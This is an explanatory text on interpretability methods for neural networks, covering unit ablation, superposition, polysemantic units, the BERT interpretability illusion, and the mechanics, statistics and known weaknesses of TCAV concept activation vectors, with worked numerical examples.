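The effect of inserting an object depended on the surroundings. Forcing on 20 door units added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited it, and most easily where there was already a window. Forcing on the same units added no door to the sky or a tree. Later layers evidently suppress the signal where a door would make no sense, so even a unit with a causal role does not determine the output alone.

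Ablation also improved the generated pictures. In about ten minutes, a person could find 20 units that tended to fire on visible flaws. Removing them lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17.

### How many units does a concept need?

These experiments show that networks use some labelled units, but nearly all of the large effects came from groups. Fong and Vedaldi used their weighted combinations to measure how many units a concept needs. With w_k as the weight of unit k, the predicted outline of a concept in a picture x is:

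M(x) = σ(Σ w_k · [A_k(x) > T_k])

The bracket equals 1 where unit k's activation A_k exceeds network dissection's threshold T_k and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. If all weights but one are zero, the formula reduces to a single unit's mask. Given enough training images, a combination should therefore do at least as well as the best single unit.

In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in conv1 and 75.7% in conv5. Most of the exceptions had few training pictures or were very small objects. Outlining a concept worked best with about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Deciding only whether a concept appeared in a picture took about 15 units for scenes and up to 50 for most other categories. For "dog" and "train", the best single unit had an IoU of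 zero on many pictures, often because its activation never reached the threshold.

Network dissection still picks out useful units. For about 82% of concepts in conv5, a unit's IoU correlated significantly with its weight in the combination, so the labelled units tend to be the main contributors. However, Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights to human labels. As with a probe, the weights are evidence that several units carry information about a concept, but not that the network's later layers combine those units in the same way.

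Different concepts can also share a unit. One conv5 unit was among the best for "sheep", "horse" and "cow", apparently because it detects the torso of a farm animal. About 15% of the units in conv1 were the best match for at least 20 concepts each, while many units in most layers were the best match for none.

### More concepts than units

The torso unit has a single meaning that lacks a label, whereas a polysemantic unit responds to several concepts that people consider unrelated. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require that changing the unit's activation affects the model's behaviour for each concept.

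Fong and Vedaldi argue that concepts have to share units because a layer has far fewer units than there are concepts in a complex scene. They might do so through superposition, the hypothesis that a layer can store more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

Suppose a layer with two units has to store three concepts. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

lamp = (1, 0), car = (−½, √3/2), tree = (−½, −√3/2)

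A picture with only a lamp produces the activations (1, 0). The dot product of these activations with each concept's direction is 1 for lamp and −½ for each of the others. Setting negative values to zero removes the false readings. But if a car and a tree appear together, their directions add up to (−1, 0), and the dot product for each is only ½. If all three objects appear, the activations cancel. The scheme therefore works only if the concepts seldom occur together. The first unit also responds to all three concepts, which makes it polysemantic.

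Interference is milder in larger layers. Two random unit vectors in a 256-dimensional space typically have a dot product of about 1/16 in size, so a layer of that size has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes a network that uses such directions as a compressed version of a larger network in which every concept would have its own unit.

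*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks that show superposition and found both clean and polysemantic units in the same layer. GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, has a similar mixture, with more polysemantic units in its later layers. In theory, this is because late features, such as a floppy ear, are rarer than edges, and rare features interfere less often when they share a unit. According to the paper, superposition itself probably carries over to real networks, but it is much less certain that the geometry found in the small ones does.

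Polysemantic units are not proof of superposition. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) recounts a mathematical result from Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that chance collisions in a network's random starting weights can produce polysemantic units even when there are more units than features. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

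### When a unit's meaning depends on the data

A unit may also appear to have one clear meaning only because researchers looked at one kind of data. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in BERT, a 2018 language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). For each unit, they identified the sentences that activated it most strongly in each of four datasets: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

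In each of three datasets, the sentences that most activated unit 221 would have suggested a convincing label for it. On Quora, the unit seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. In a Wikipedia collection, its top sentences described events on particular dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

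Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the model had selected them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from units, in 82% of those from random directions, and in 14% of randomly drawn sets. On average, each unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the collections occupy different regions of activation space, so the sentences farthest along a direction come from a different region in each collection. Second, sentences near one another tend to be about similar things, so the top ten will usually have something in common even if the direction means nothing. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

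Some directions kept a meaning across collections. For common words, the researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. Within one collection this happened for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs, against 1.7% by chance, but it held in all four collections for only 1.9%. Most relationships between units and words were therefore specific to certain collections. A unit's apparent meaning in an image network could also depend on the dataset, since Broden is a limited sample of pictures.

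### Special axes without one concept each

In BERT, random directions looked as meaningful as single units, but in AlexNet, randomly rotating the units removed 80% of the unique detectors. The BERT annotators saw only top-activating examples, while the AlexNet study computed intersection over union (IoU) over the whole data set. The layers also differ in whether they have what Barez and colleagues call a privileged basis.

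A layer has a privileged basis if the network treats its axes differently from other directions. Replacing negative values with zero creates such a basis because it acts on each unit separately. For example, this rule turns the activations (3, −3) into (3, 0). If the same activations are first rotated by 45 degrees to (0, −4.2), the rule turns them into (0, 0) and the signal is lost. Training can therefore favor aligning concepts with units in such a layer. The BERT vectors came from the residual stream, the model's main channel between layers, where no such rule distinguishes the axes from other directions.

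A network can have a privileged basis even if its units respond to more than one concept. Suppose a unit in AlexNet fires on both lamps and horses. It can still pass the IoU threshold of 0.04 for "lamp", and network dissection reports only its best label. A random rotation mixes the unit with 255 others, and the label disappears. The number of detectors would fall in this way whether each unit responded to one concept or several. The rotation experiment is therefore no evidence against polysemantic units or concepts that need several units. Zhou and colleagues wrote in their extended account of network dissection that a concept will often align with a combination of several units.

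Research on language models moved away from single units in the early 2020s, largely towards directions learned by sparse autoencoders, but recent results have partly restored the case for units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the units inside a model's MLP blocks, which have a privileged basis. It found that these units describe the model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and that about 100 of them are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which replace an MLP block with a wider one that has few active features at a time, and found that many of the learned features are effectively single units. Learned features still score higher than units on standard tests of interpretability.

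Designers can also make units easier to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that keeps only the most active units in each MLP block, and most of its units have a single clear meaning. Making the blocks moderately wider can offset the loss in performance.

Current evidence suggests that small groups of units are a better place to look for a concept than single units or arbitrary directions, at least in layers with a privileged basis. The distinction matters less for evaluating explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues, for example, count any number computed from the input as a "unit", including a weighted combination chosen to match a concept.

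## How does TCAV measure a concept's influence on a prediction?

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to measure how a network's later layers respond to a concept, which Fong and Vedaldi's fitted weights do not measure. TCAV first finds a direction for the concept in a layer's activation space, then calculates whether a small step along that direction would raise or lower the network's score for a class. This gives one number between 0 and 1 for each combination of concept, class and layer.

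### From example pictures to a direction

A user defines a concept by collecting pictures that show it, plus a second set of random pictures for comparison. For "curly", the first set might contain both hairstyles and textures. Unlike in Broden, nobody has to outline the concept in each picture, and the pictures can come from outside the network's training data. The user can therefore test a concept that the network's developers never labelled, even after the network has been trained.

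The user runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and records the activations, which form a vector f(x) for each picture x. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original code by default uses a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the concept's examples.

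Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the classifier for "striped" learns the weight vector (3, 4). This vector has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a CAV of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8). A step of length one towards "striped" raises the first activation by 0.6 and the second by 0.8.

Up to this point TCAV is the same as probing. Kim and colleagues also used the classifiers as ordinary probes, measuring their accuracy on held-out pictures. Classifiers for colours did well in every layer, while those for people and objects improved in the later layers. They treated these accuracies as a lower bound on what each layer has learned, since a concept may be present in a form that a linear classifier misses.

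"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" describes two visual checks of whether the directions matched the intended concepts. The first sorted pictures by how closely their activations pointed in the same direction as a CAV, measured by cosine similarity. Among pictures of stripes, the three most similar to the "CEO" vector were pinstripes, and among pictures of neckties, the three most similar to the "model women" vector showed women wearing neckties. The second check started from a random image and adjusted it to activate a CAV as strongly as possible, which produced recognisable patterns for "knitted", "corgi" and "Siberian husky". Both checks support the directions, but the pinstripes also suggest that the "CEO" vector had captured business clothes, which is not quite the intended concept.

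### From a direction to a score

Let h be the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the score, or logit, for one class. The sensitivity of picture x to the concept is the rate at which that score changes as the activations move along the CAV:

S(x) = lim [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v, as ε approaches 0

The dot product of the gradient ∇h(f(x)) with v gives a single value per picture and concept, where a saliency map has thousands.

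Here are five zebra pictures in the layer with two activations, using v = (0.6, 0.8):

| Picture | Gradient of the zebra score | S | Does a step towards "striped" raise the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | Yes |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | Yes |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | Yes |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −0.6 | No |
| 5 | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 | Yes |

For picture 2, raising the first activation lowers the zebra score and raising the second increases it. The CAV gives the second more weight, so the net effect is slightly positive, at −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2.

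The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is above zero:

TCAV score = (number of pictures in the class with S > 0) / (number of pictures in the class)

In the example, S is positive for four pictures out of five, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A TCAV score near 1 means a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score for almost every zebra picture, and one near 0 means it does so for almost none. Random directions give a TCAV score of 0.5 on average, so 0.5 is neutral.

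S is a derivative, so it only describes the effect of a tiny step from the current activations. If the zebra score rises with stripes up to a point and then levels off, S will be zero for a boldly striped zebra, even though removing its stripes might change the network's answer. Ablation can detect that dependence.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tested how well S predicts the effect of a real change to an image. They trained a network on microscope images of lymph nodes after increasing the contrast of the cancerous tissue, so that contrast became a clue. They then changed each image's contrast by 3% and recorded how far the prediction moved. In an early layer, the ranking of images by S had no significant relation to the measured effects (rank correlation −0.09). In three later layers, S put 68% to 70% of image pairs in the right order, compared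 with 50% for guessing. Their own method, which compares the class probability before and after a step of fixed size along the CAV, ordered 83% to 92% of pairs correctly, depending on the layer. Kim and colleagues built TCAV to explain whole classes, so ranking single images goes beyond its intended use, but the class score is a count based on these same values of S.

### Counting only the signs

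The TCAV score does not depend on the size of S. If the four positive values in the example were 0.001 each and the negative one were −50, the score would still be 0.8, although the average of S would be about −10. A high score therefore means that a concept's effect is consistent across pictures, but it may be tiny. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could also use the sizes, but they chose the count because it is easy to interpret.

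Counting signs also makes the score less stable. Each new set of random pictures produces a slightly different CAV, which can change the sign of S for a picture where S is close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The variance of S shrinks at the same rate. But in their experiments the variance of the TCAV score usually levelled off, because S kept changing sign for pictures where it was near zero, even as the CAV became more precise. An analyst could get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over many runs, each with a modest number of random pictures, since the variance of that average falls in inverse proportion to the number of runs.

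In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) propose replacing each yes-or-no vote with a gradual one, Φ(S/τ), where τ is the standard deviation of S over repeated draws of the example pictures and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. If τ is 0.2 for all five zebras, their votes are about 0.999, 0.84, 0.98, 0.001 and 0.98, and the score is 0.76. Schnoor and colleagues also disagree with the advice to split the random pictures over many runs. If S is normally distributed, a smooth score from a single CAV trained on all the pictures can have the same average as the multi-run score and no more variance.

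This makes the score steadier, but the vote measures how certain the sign of S is rather than how much the concept matters. A tiny S still counts as almost a full vote if nearly every CAV gives it the same sign.

### When the class score is linear

If the class score is a linear function of the layer's activations, h(a) = w·a + b, then the gradient is w and S = w·v for every picture. S is positive for all of them or for none, so the TCAV score can only be 1 or 0.

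With w = (1, −0.7) and the same CAV as before, S is 0.6 − 0.56 = 0.04 for every zebra, so the score is 1. With w = (1, −0.8), S is −0.04 and the score is 0. A slight change in one weight moves the score from one end of the scale to the other, even though the concept has little effect in either case.

*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) states this result as a theorem and points out that it usually applies to the average-pooling layer of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, where only a linear step remains before the class scores. Averaging over repeated runs can still produce a number between 0 and 1 in such a layer, but that number is the share of runs in which S was positive and contains no information about differences between pictures.

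Pfau and colleagues noticed that TCAV scores move further from neutral as the chosen layer gets closer to the output. They attributed this to the rest of the network becoming more nearly linear. A more extreme score in a later layer is therefore poor evidence that the concept has more influence there.

### The significance test

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even two sets chosen at random. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the classifier typically 500 times, pairing the same concept pictures with different random pictures each time. They compute a TCAV score for each run and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average differs from 0.5. They also halve the significance threshold, a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses. In conference slides, they instead describe comparing the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which should give similar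 results because random CAVs' scores average about 0.5.

With 500 runs, an average score only slightly different from 0.5 can pass this test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009. An average of 0.53 is then more than three standard errors from 0.5, so it is highly statistically significant, though few people would call the concept important.

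A second weakness is that the concept pictures stay the same in every run. Even if they are fifty arbitrary photographs, they will differ from other photographs in some way, perhaps because more of them happen to contain grass. Every CAV trained on them will reflect that difference, so the scores may fall consistently on one side of 0.5. The test then correctly finds that the scores are consistent, even though the "concept" is only a result of which photographs happened to be selected.

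Pfau and colleagues applied the test to pairs that should be unrelated, colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark", and every pair came out as significant. They proposed a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the concept pictures, trains CAVs on the shuffled labels and counts how often these CAVs score at least as far from neutral as the real one. For the shark textures, the permutation test reduced false positives from 100% to 60% with TCAV's own sensitivity calculation. With their fixed-size step instead, the rate fell to 13%, and to zero after correcting for the number of tests.

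These percentages come from few tests, probably 15 for the sharks (three textures in five layers). Pfau and colleagues also chose the pairs by intuition, and nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it classifies sharks. But when they repeated two of the 2018 experiments on GoogLeNet, the t-test again found every result significant, so it filtered out nothing. In Kim and colleagues' study, the test did remove a misleading result in one layer, where "dotted" had a high score for zebras.

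The number of runs is easy to overlook. The example on Kim and colleagues' code page sets the number of random experiments to two, so copying it gives a much weaker check than the one in the paper.

### Comparing one concept with another

The CAVs of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions because both concepts differ from random pictures in much the same way. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues train the classifier on one concept against the other instead of against random pictures, which produces a relative CAV. With more than two concepts, the classifier separates one from a mixture of the others, for example striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones. Many of the paper's experiments use relative CAVs.

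A relative score depends on the alternative the analyst picks, so it can change even when the network and the concept stay the same. If the analyst swaps the two sets of pictures, the boundary stays where it is and the CAV reverses. In the zebra example, the CAV becomes (−0.6, −0.8), every S changes sign, and the score falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The scores of two concepts compared with each other therefore add up to 1 unless some S is exactly zero. If brown hair scores high against black hair, black hair must score low, even if both raise the class score when compared with random pictures. The low score only means that black hair raises the class score less than brown hair does.

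### Zebras, aprons and ping-pong balls

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, another widely used image classifier. Many results were unsurprising: red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For "dumbbell", they collected 30 pictures of each concept from an image search and found that arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with an earlier visualisation, in which an image generated so that a network would recognise it as a dumbbell also showed an arm holding the dumbbell.

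The dumbbell result is the most interesting, because an arm is not part of a dumbbell and a second method had also linked the two. The other results mainly check that TCAV doesn't give absurd answers, since a high score for stripes would seem plausible even if it were wrong.

The same experiments found associations with gender and race, although neither network had labels for them. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". For "ping-pong ball", the score for one racial group stood out, an association that an earlier study had already found by inspecting pictures. Such results make TCAV attractive for auditing, because an auditor can test for a bias without retraining the network or labelling its training data.

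These results are evidence that the apron score rises along a direction that separates pictures of women from the comparison pictures. That direction may also reflect differences in hair, clothing or background. The experiment did not test which of these the network responds to, or how many pictures the network would classify differently if the person in them changed. The significance test adds little support, because every colour that Pfau and colleagues tried on the apron class also passed it.

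Kim and colleagues also compared layers and found that the race concept had a stronger signal for the ping-pong ball class in layers close to the output, whereas textures such as stripes influenced the zebra score in earlier layers. They interpret scores near the output as measuring a more direct influence on the prediction. The pattern for race may come partly from later layers being closer to linear, which pushes scores towards 0 or 1 for any concept.

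In an appendix, Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network give a wrong answer. They altered random noise and a picture of something other than a zebra so that the network classified both as zebras. The TCAV scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras, so unusual scores might help detect adversarial examples. They say this simple experiment may not be enough for a defence. They used a basic one-step attack, and an attacker who knew about the check could also try to imitate the usual scores.

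### Captions with a known answer

For a stronger test of TCAV, Kim and colleagues needed networks whose reliance on a concept they could also measure without it. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one, so that a network could learn to classify by the picture, the written word or both. They trained four networks with different amounts of caption noise. With no noise, every cab picture contained the word "cab". At 30% noise, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in 30% of pictures.

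Kim et al. tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it relied on. If accuracy stayed high, the network could use the picture itself. They then compared this accuracy with TCAV scores for two concepts. The examples were pictures of the class for the image concept, and captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels for the caption concept.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the image concept had a high TCAV score in all of them. For cucumbers, whether the picture or the caption mattered more depended on the network. Accuracy without captions rose as the captions became noisier, and the TCAV score for the image concept rose with it.

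This is the best evidence in the paper that TCAV scores track what a network uses, because it compares them with something other than the researchers' expectations. The cucumber result is useful because a method that always scored the picture higher would have failed on it. But the paper reports the match for two classes and four networks, and gives no statistic for how close it was. The comparison is also approximate, because high accuracy without captions shows that the picture is sufficient for the network, which might still use the caption when there is one. Both concepts were real clues, so the experiment did not test whether an irrelevant concept would get a neutral score, and the apron and shark experiments suggest that it often would not.

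### What people saw in saliency maps

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could learn the same thing from saliency maps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used two of the same networks, the ones with 0% and 100% caption noise. The maps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two refinements of the plain gradient map.

Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on a scale of 1 to 10, and how confident they were on a scale of 1 to 5.

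The maps correctly conveyed which concept was more important 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. In more than half of the conditions, workers either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or picked the wrong one. For cabs, with the network trained without caption noise, they thought the caption mattered more, when the network relied mostly on the picture. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one of the two kinds of map conveyed the right answer, the other failed to.

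This is good evidence that people can't reliably judge the relative importance of two concepts from these maps. It is weaker evidence that TCAV explains networks better to people, because the study compared workers' readings of the maps with a calculated score that no worker saw. A fairer test would have shown a second group the TCAV results and asked them the same questions, and preferably some about what the scores do not mean.

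### A disagreement with a doctor

The last experiment in the main paper used a medical network that examines photographs of the retina and grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. The experiment used these signs as its concepts, and a medical expert indicated which signs belong to which grade.

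For grade 4, the TCAV scores matched the doctor's judgment. They were high for signs of advanced disease and low for a sign that the doctor did not associate with this grade. For grade 1, the score was high for microaneurysms, as it should be, but also for a broader category of aneurysms that the doctor associated with grade 2. The network was also less accurate on grade 1 than on grade 4, according to the slides by Kim and colleagues.

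Kim and colleagues connect the disagreement to the network's known tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less importance for grade 1. A saliency map could not easily have prompted such a specific, useful comment, since both kinds of aneurysm are small marks on the same blood vessels.

The explanation of the error is less convincing. The high TCAV score means that the sign raises the network's score for grade 1, which on its own would push pictures towards grade 1. The sign could explain why mild cases end up as grade 2 only if it raised the grade 2 score even more, and a TCAV score for one class doesn't measure the effect on other classes. Pfau and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring changes in a class's probability, which falls when another class's score rises faster.

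Kim and colleagues did not retrain the network with less weight on the sign, so they did not test whether the doctor's correction would have reduced the errors. They also consulted only one doctor. Where her view differs from the network's scores, the experiment can't show which is the better guide to the disease, although the network's poor accuracy on grade 1 supports her view.

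## When is a concept vector misleading?

The gradient shows exactly how a class score responds to a small step along a CAV. But if the direction labelled "stripes" partly represents grass or noise, the TCAV score describes the network's response to that mixture. Most known faults of CAVs are mismatches of this kind between a direction and its label.

### Why a good classifier can give a bad direction

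A linear classifier is trained to separate two sets of activations, and the weights that do this best can point well away from the concept. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this to brain researchers, who often took a large classifier weight as a sign that a brain area was involved in a task. Haufe and colleagues warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

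Their simplest example carries over to a layer with two units. Let s be 1 in pictures with the concept and 0 in pictures without it. Let d be noise that averages zero and has nothing to do with the concept, such as variation in lighting. Unit 1 responds to both, and unit 2 responds only to the noise:

a₁ = s + d and a₂ = d

Unit 1 is an unreliable detector by itself, because strong noise can hide the concept. Subtracting unit 2 removes the noise, since a₁ − a₂ = s. The best classifier therefore has the weights (1, −1). It makes no mistakes, but it weights unit 2 as heavily as unit 1, even though unit 2 has no information about the concept.

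With the difference of means, by contrast, the noise averages out in both sets. The mean activations are (1, 0) with the concept and (0, 0) without it, so their difference is (1, 0), which is exactly how the activations change when the concept appears in a picture.

The TCAV score can reverse depending on whether the concept vector is the difference of means or the classifier's direction. Suppose the gradient of the class score is (1, 2) for every picture. The concept raises unit 1, so it raises the class score. The difference of means, (1, 0), gives S = 1, while the classifier's direction, (1, −1), gives S = 1 − 2 = −1. The TCAV score is therefore 1 with the difference of means and 0 with the classifier's direction.

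Statisticians call unit 2 a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is unusual, and age gets a nonzero weight. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) works out the best weights for any mixture of signal and noise. If unit 2 picks up the noise at only half strength, they are (1, −2), so the irrelevant unit has the larger weight in magnitude.

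The error is smaller when each unit has its own noise as well, because subtraction then works less well. If this separate noise has the same variance as the shared noise, the best weights are proportional to (2, −1), about 27 degrees from the concept instead of 45.

Haufe and colleagues also give a correction, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how strongly the units vary together. Let p be the variance of s and q the variance of d. Unit 1 then has variance p + q, unit 2 has variance q, and their covariance is q. Multiplying by the weights (1, −1) gives:

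(p + q − q, q − q) = (p, 0)

The result points along unit 1 only, as it should. Linear discriminant analysis is a classifier whose weights are the difference between the class means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that the correction cancels this inverse and leaves the difference between the means.

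### Replacing the classifier

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied this correction to CAVs in *Navigating Neural Space*. Their pattern-based CAV comes from predicting the activations from the concept label, whereas an ordinary CAV comes from predicting the label from the activations. For binary labels, the pattern-based CAV equals the difference of means.

To find out which vector is more accurate, they measured the true direction by making pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept, such as the same skin photograph with and without a timestamp, and recording how the activations changed. For the other two data sets, they brightened X-rays of hands and swapped the body parts of computer-generated birds. On all three data sets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's CAV in each of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers. The support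 vector machine was better at telling which pictures contained the concept, as the two-unit example would suggest.

The birds also provided a test of TCAV. Each of ten classes had exactly one defining part, such as the wings or the beak, and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave scores as far as possible from the neutral 0.5, and the CAVs from classifiers did not. But Pahde and colleagues measured distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a score of 0 would look as good as a score of 1, even though it would mean that the defining part counts against its class. In ResNet18 every kind of CAV got a perfect result, but this is weak evidence for any of them, because scores computed at layers near the output tend towards 0 or 1 whatever the CAV's direction.

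Pahde and colleagues then used CAVs to make networks unlearn a shortcut. They had added timestamps to some melanoma pictures, so the networks learned to treat a timestamp as a sign of cancer. They then retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. In VGG16, the share of pixel importance that fell on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26% when they computed the CAV with the difference of means, but only to 55% with the support vector machine. The difference of means sometimes lowered accuracy on clean pictures. In ResNet18, that accuracy fell from 84% to 76%, while accuracy on pictures with timestamps rose from 54% to 73%.

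Although the difference of means ignores noise unrelated to the concept, it absorbs whatever tends to accompany the concept in the examples. This is why removing a smile with White's vector also made faces more masculine. The classifier can avoid this problem. Suppose unit 1 responds to stripes and unit 2 to grass, and grass appears in 80% of the striped pictures but only 20% of the comparison pictures. The difference of means is (1, 0.6), which includes a good deal of grass. A support vector machine would choose (1, 0), because stripes alone separate the two sets with the widest gap. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work.

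In practice the two kinds of vector can be nearly the same. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) proved in *Concept activation vectors* that ridge regression, which penalises large weights, approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows. They also showed that FastCAV, a recent method that sounds different, gives exactly the same direction. This may partly explain why Wenkmann and Garreau found very similar CAVs across methods while Pahde and colleagues found clear differences.

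Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means to anyone who needs a stable direction and cite a speed-up of about 46 times over fitting a classifier. Newer methods have started to use it, including *ConEx* (2026), which draws saliency maps for concepts and builds its CAVs this way because the resulting vectors are less sensitive to disturbances.

### The comparison pictures

A CAV describes how the concept pictures differ from the comparison pictures, so changing the comparison changes what the vector means. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, encountered this problem with a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma. They built CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, using 70 pictures of each. The CAV classifiers were right only 50% to 65% of the time when the comparison pictures were random, and 60% to 75% of the time when experts had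 labelled the comparison pictures as lacking the sign.

But with the more accurate CAVs, the vector for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the one for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". Their cosine similarity was only 0.11, but the "regular" vector's similarity to every other concept vector was zero or negative. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this is because the two concepts shared a comparison set. Simple geometry supports this explanation. If the average activations for "regular", "irregular" and "absent" are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so two difference-of-means vectors that both start at "absent" are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Each vector partly represents the presence of any vascular structure. A relative CAV, which compares regular structures directly with irregular ones, would remove that shared part.

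Plausible TCAV scores are poor evidence that a CAV matches its label. In a study by Nicolson and colleagues, irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect, and for many signs the scores agreed across layers, whichever comparison set the researchers used. They nevertheless concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores for the medical signs.

Someone could also exploit this dependence. Schnoor and colleagues showed with a small image classifier that a manipulated CAV can push the TCAV scores of chosen classes towards 0 or 1 without changing the network. They present this as a worst case, and they worked with activations, so it is unclear how easily anyone could do the same by selecting pictures. They leave defences to later work. Publishing both sets of pictures would at least let other people repeat the test with pictures of their own.

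Larger samples and the gradual votes of Schnoor and colleagues largely solve the problem of variation between random draws, but they don't correct a badly chosen pool of pictures. More pictures from such a pool only make the CAV converge more reliably on the wrong direction.

### The source of the concept pictures

The pictures that define the concept matter just as much. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained two CAVs for each of 32 concepts in the same scene classifier, one using the ADE20k part of Broden and the other using the Pascal part. The vectors detected their concepts fairly well, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. For "rock" it was slightly negative.

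Low similarity between two CAVs doesn't prove that they captured different properties, since many weightings can separate the same pictures in a space with hundreds of dimensions. But TCAV takes the dot product of the gradient and the CAV, so two nearly perpendicular CAVs can easily produce different scores even if both are good detectors.

The labels from network dissection also depend on the picture collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units with both ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 received very different labels. One unit was labelled as a pool table detector with ADE20k and as a horse detector with Pascal. A simpler method, which predicts the network's answer from the concepts in a picture, linked corn fields to dogs when it used Pascal but not when it used ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such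 differences cause much of the disagreement.

One recommendation is to choose concept pictures that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible but hard to carry out, because few large image collections have concept labels. It also restricts TCAV users, who could otherwise take pictures from anywhere.

### Concepts that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled if it also responds to a concept other than the one it is labelled with. To study this, they generated Elements, a data set of simple shapes whose colours and textures they could control. They trained one network on pictures where colour and shape were independent, a second on pictures where only triangles could be red, and a third on pictures where all triangles and no other shapes were red.

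The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept are. CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts tended to point in opposing directions, so a "red" vector also partly means "not blue" and "not green".

Nicolson and colleagues then ran TCAV on the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. In the network trained on pictures where colour was independent of shape, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the network trained on pictures where only triangles were red, "red" also had a high score. The researchers consider this score misleading because the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test pictures, including those that weren't red.

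Perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red, but it may still use red. In its training data, a red shape was always a triangle, so red was valid evidence for the class. A better test would show the network a red striped square and check whether the score for "striped triangles" rises.

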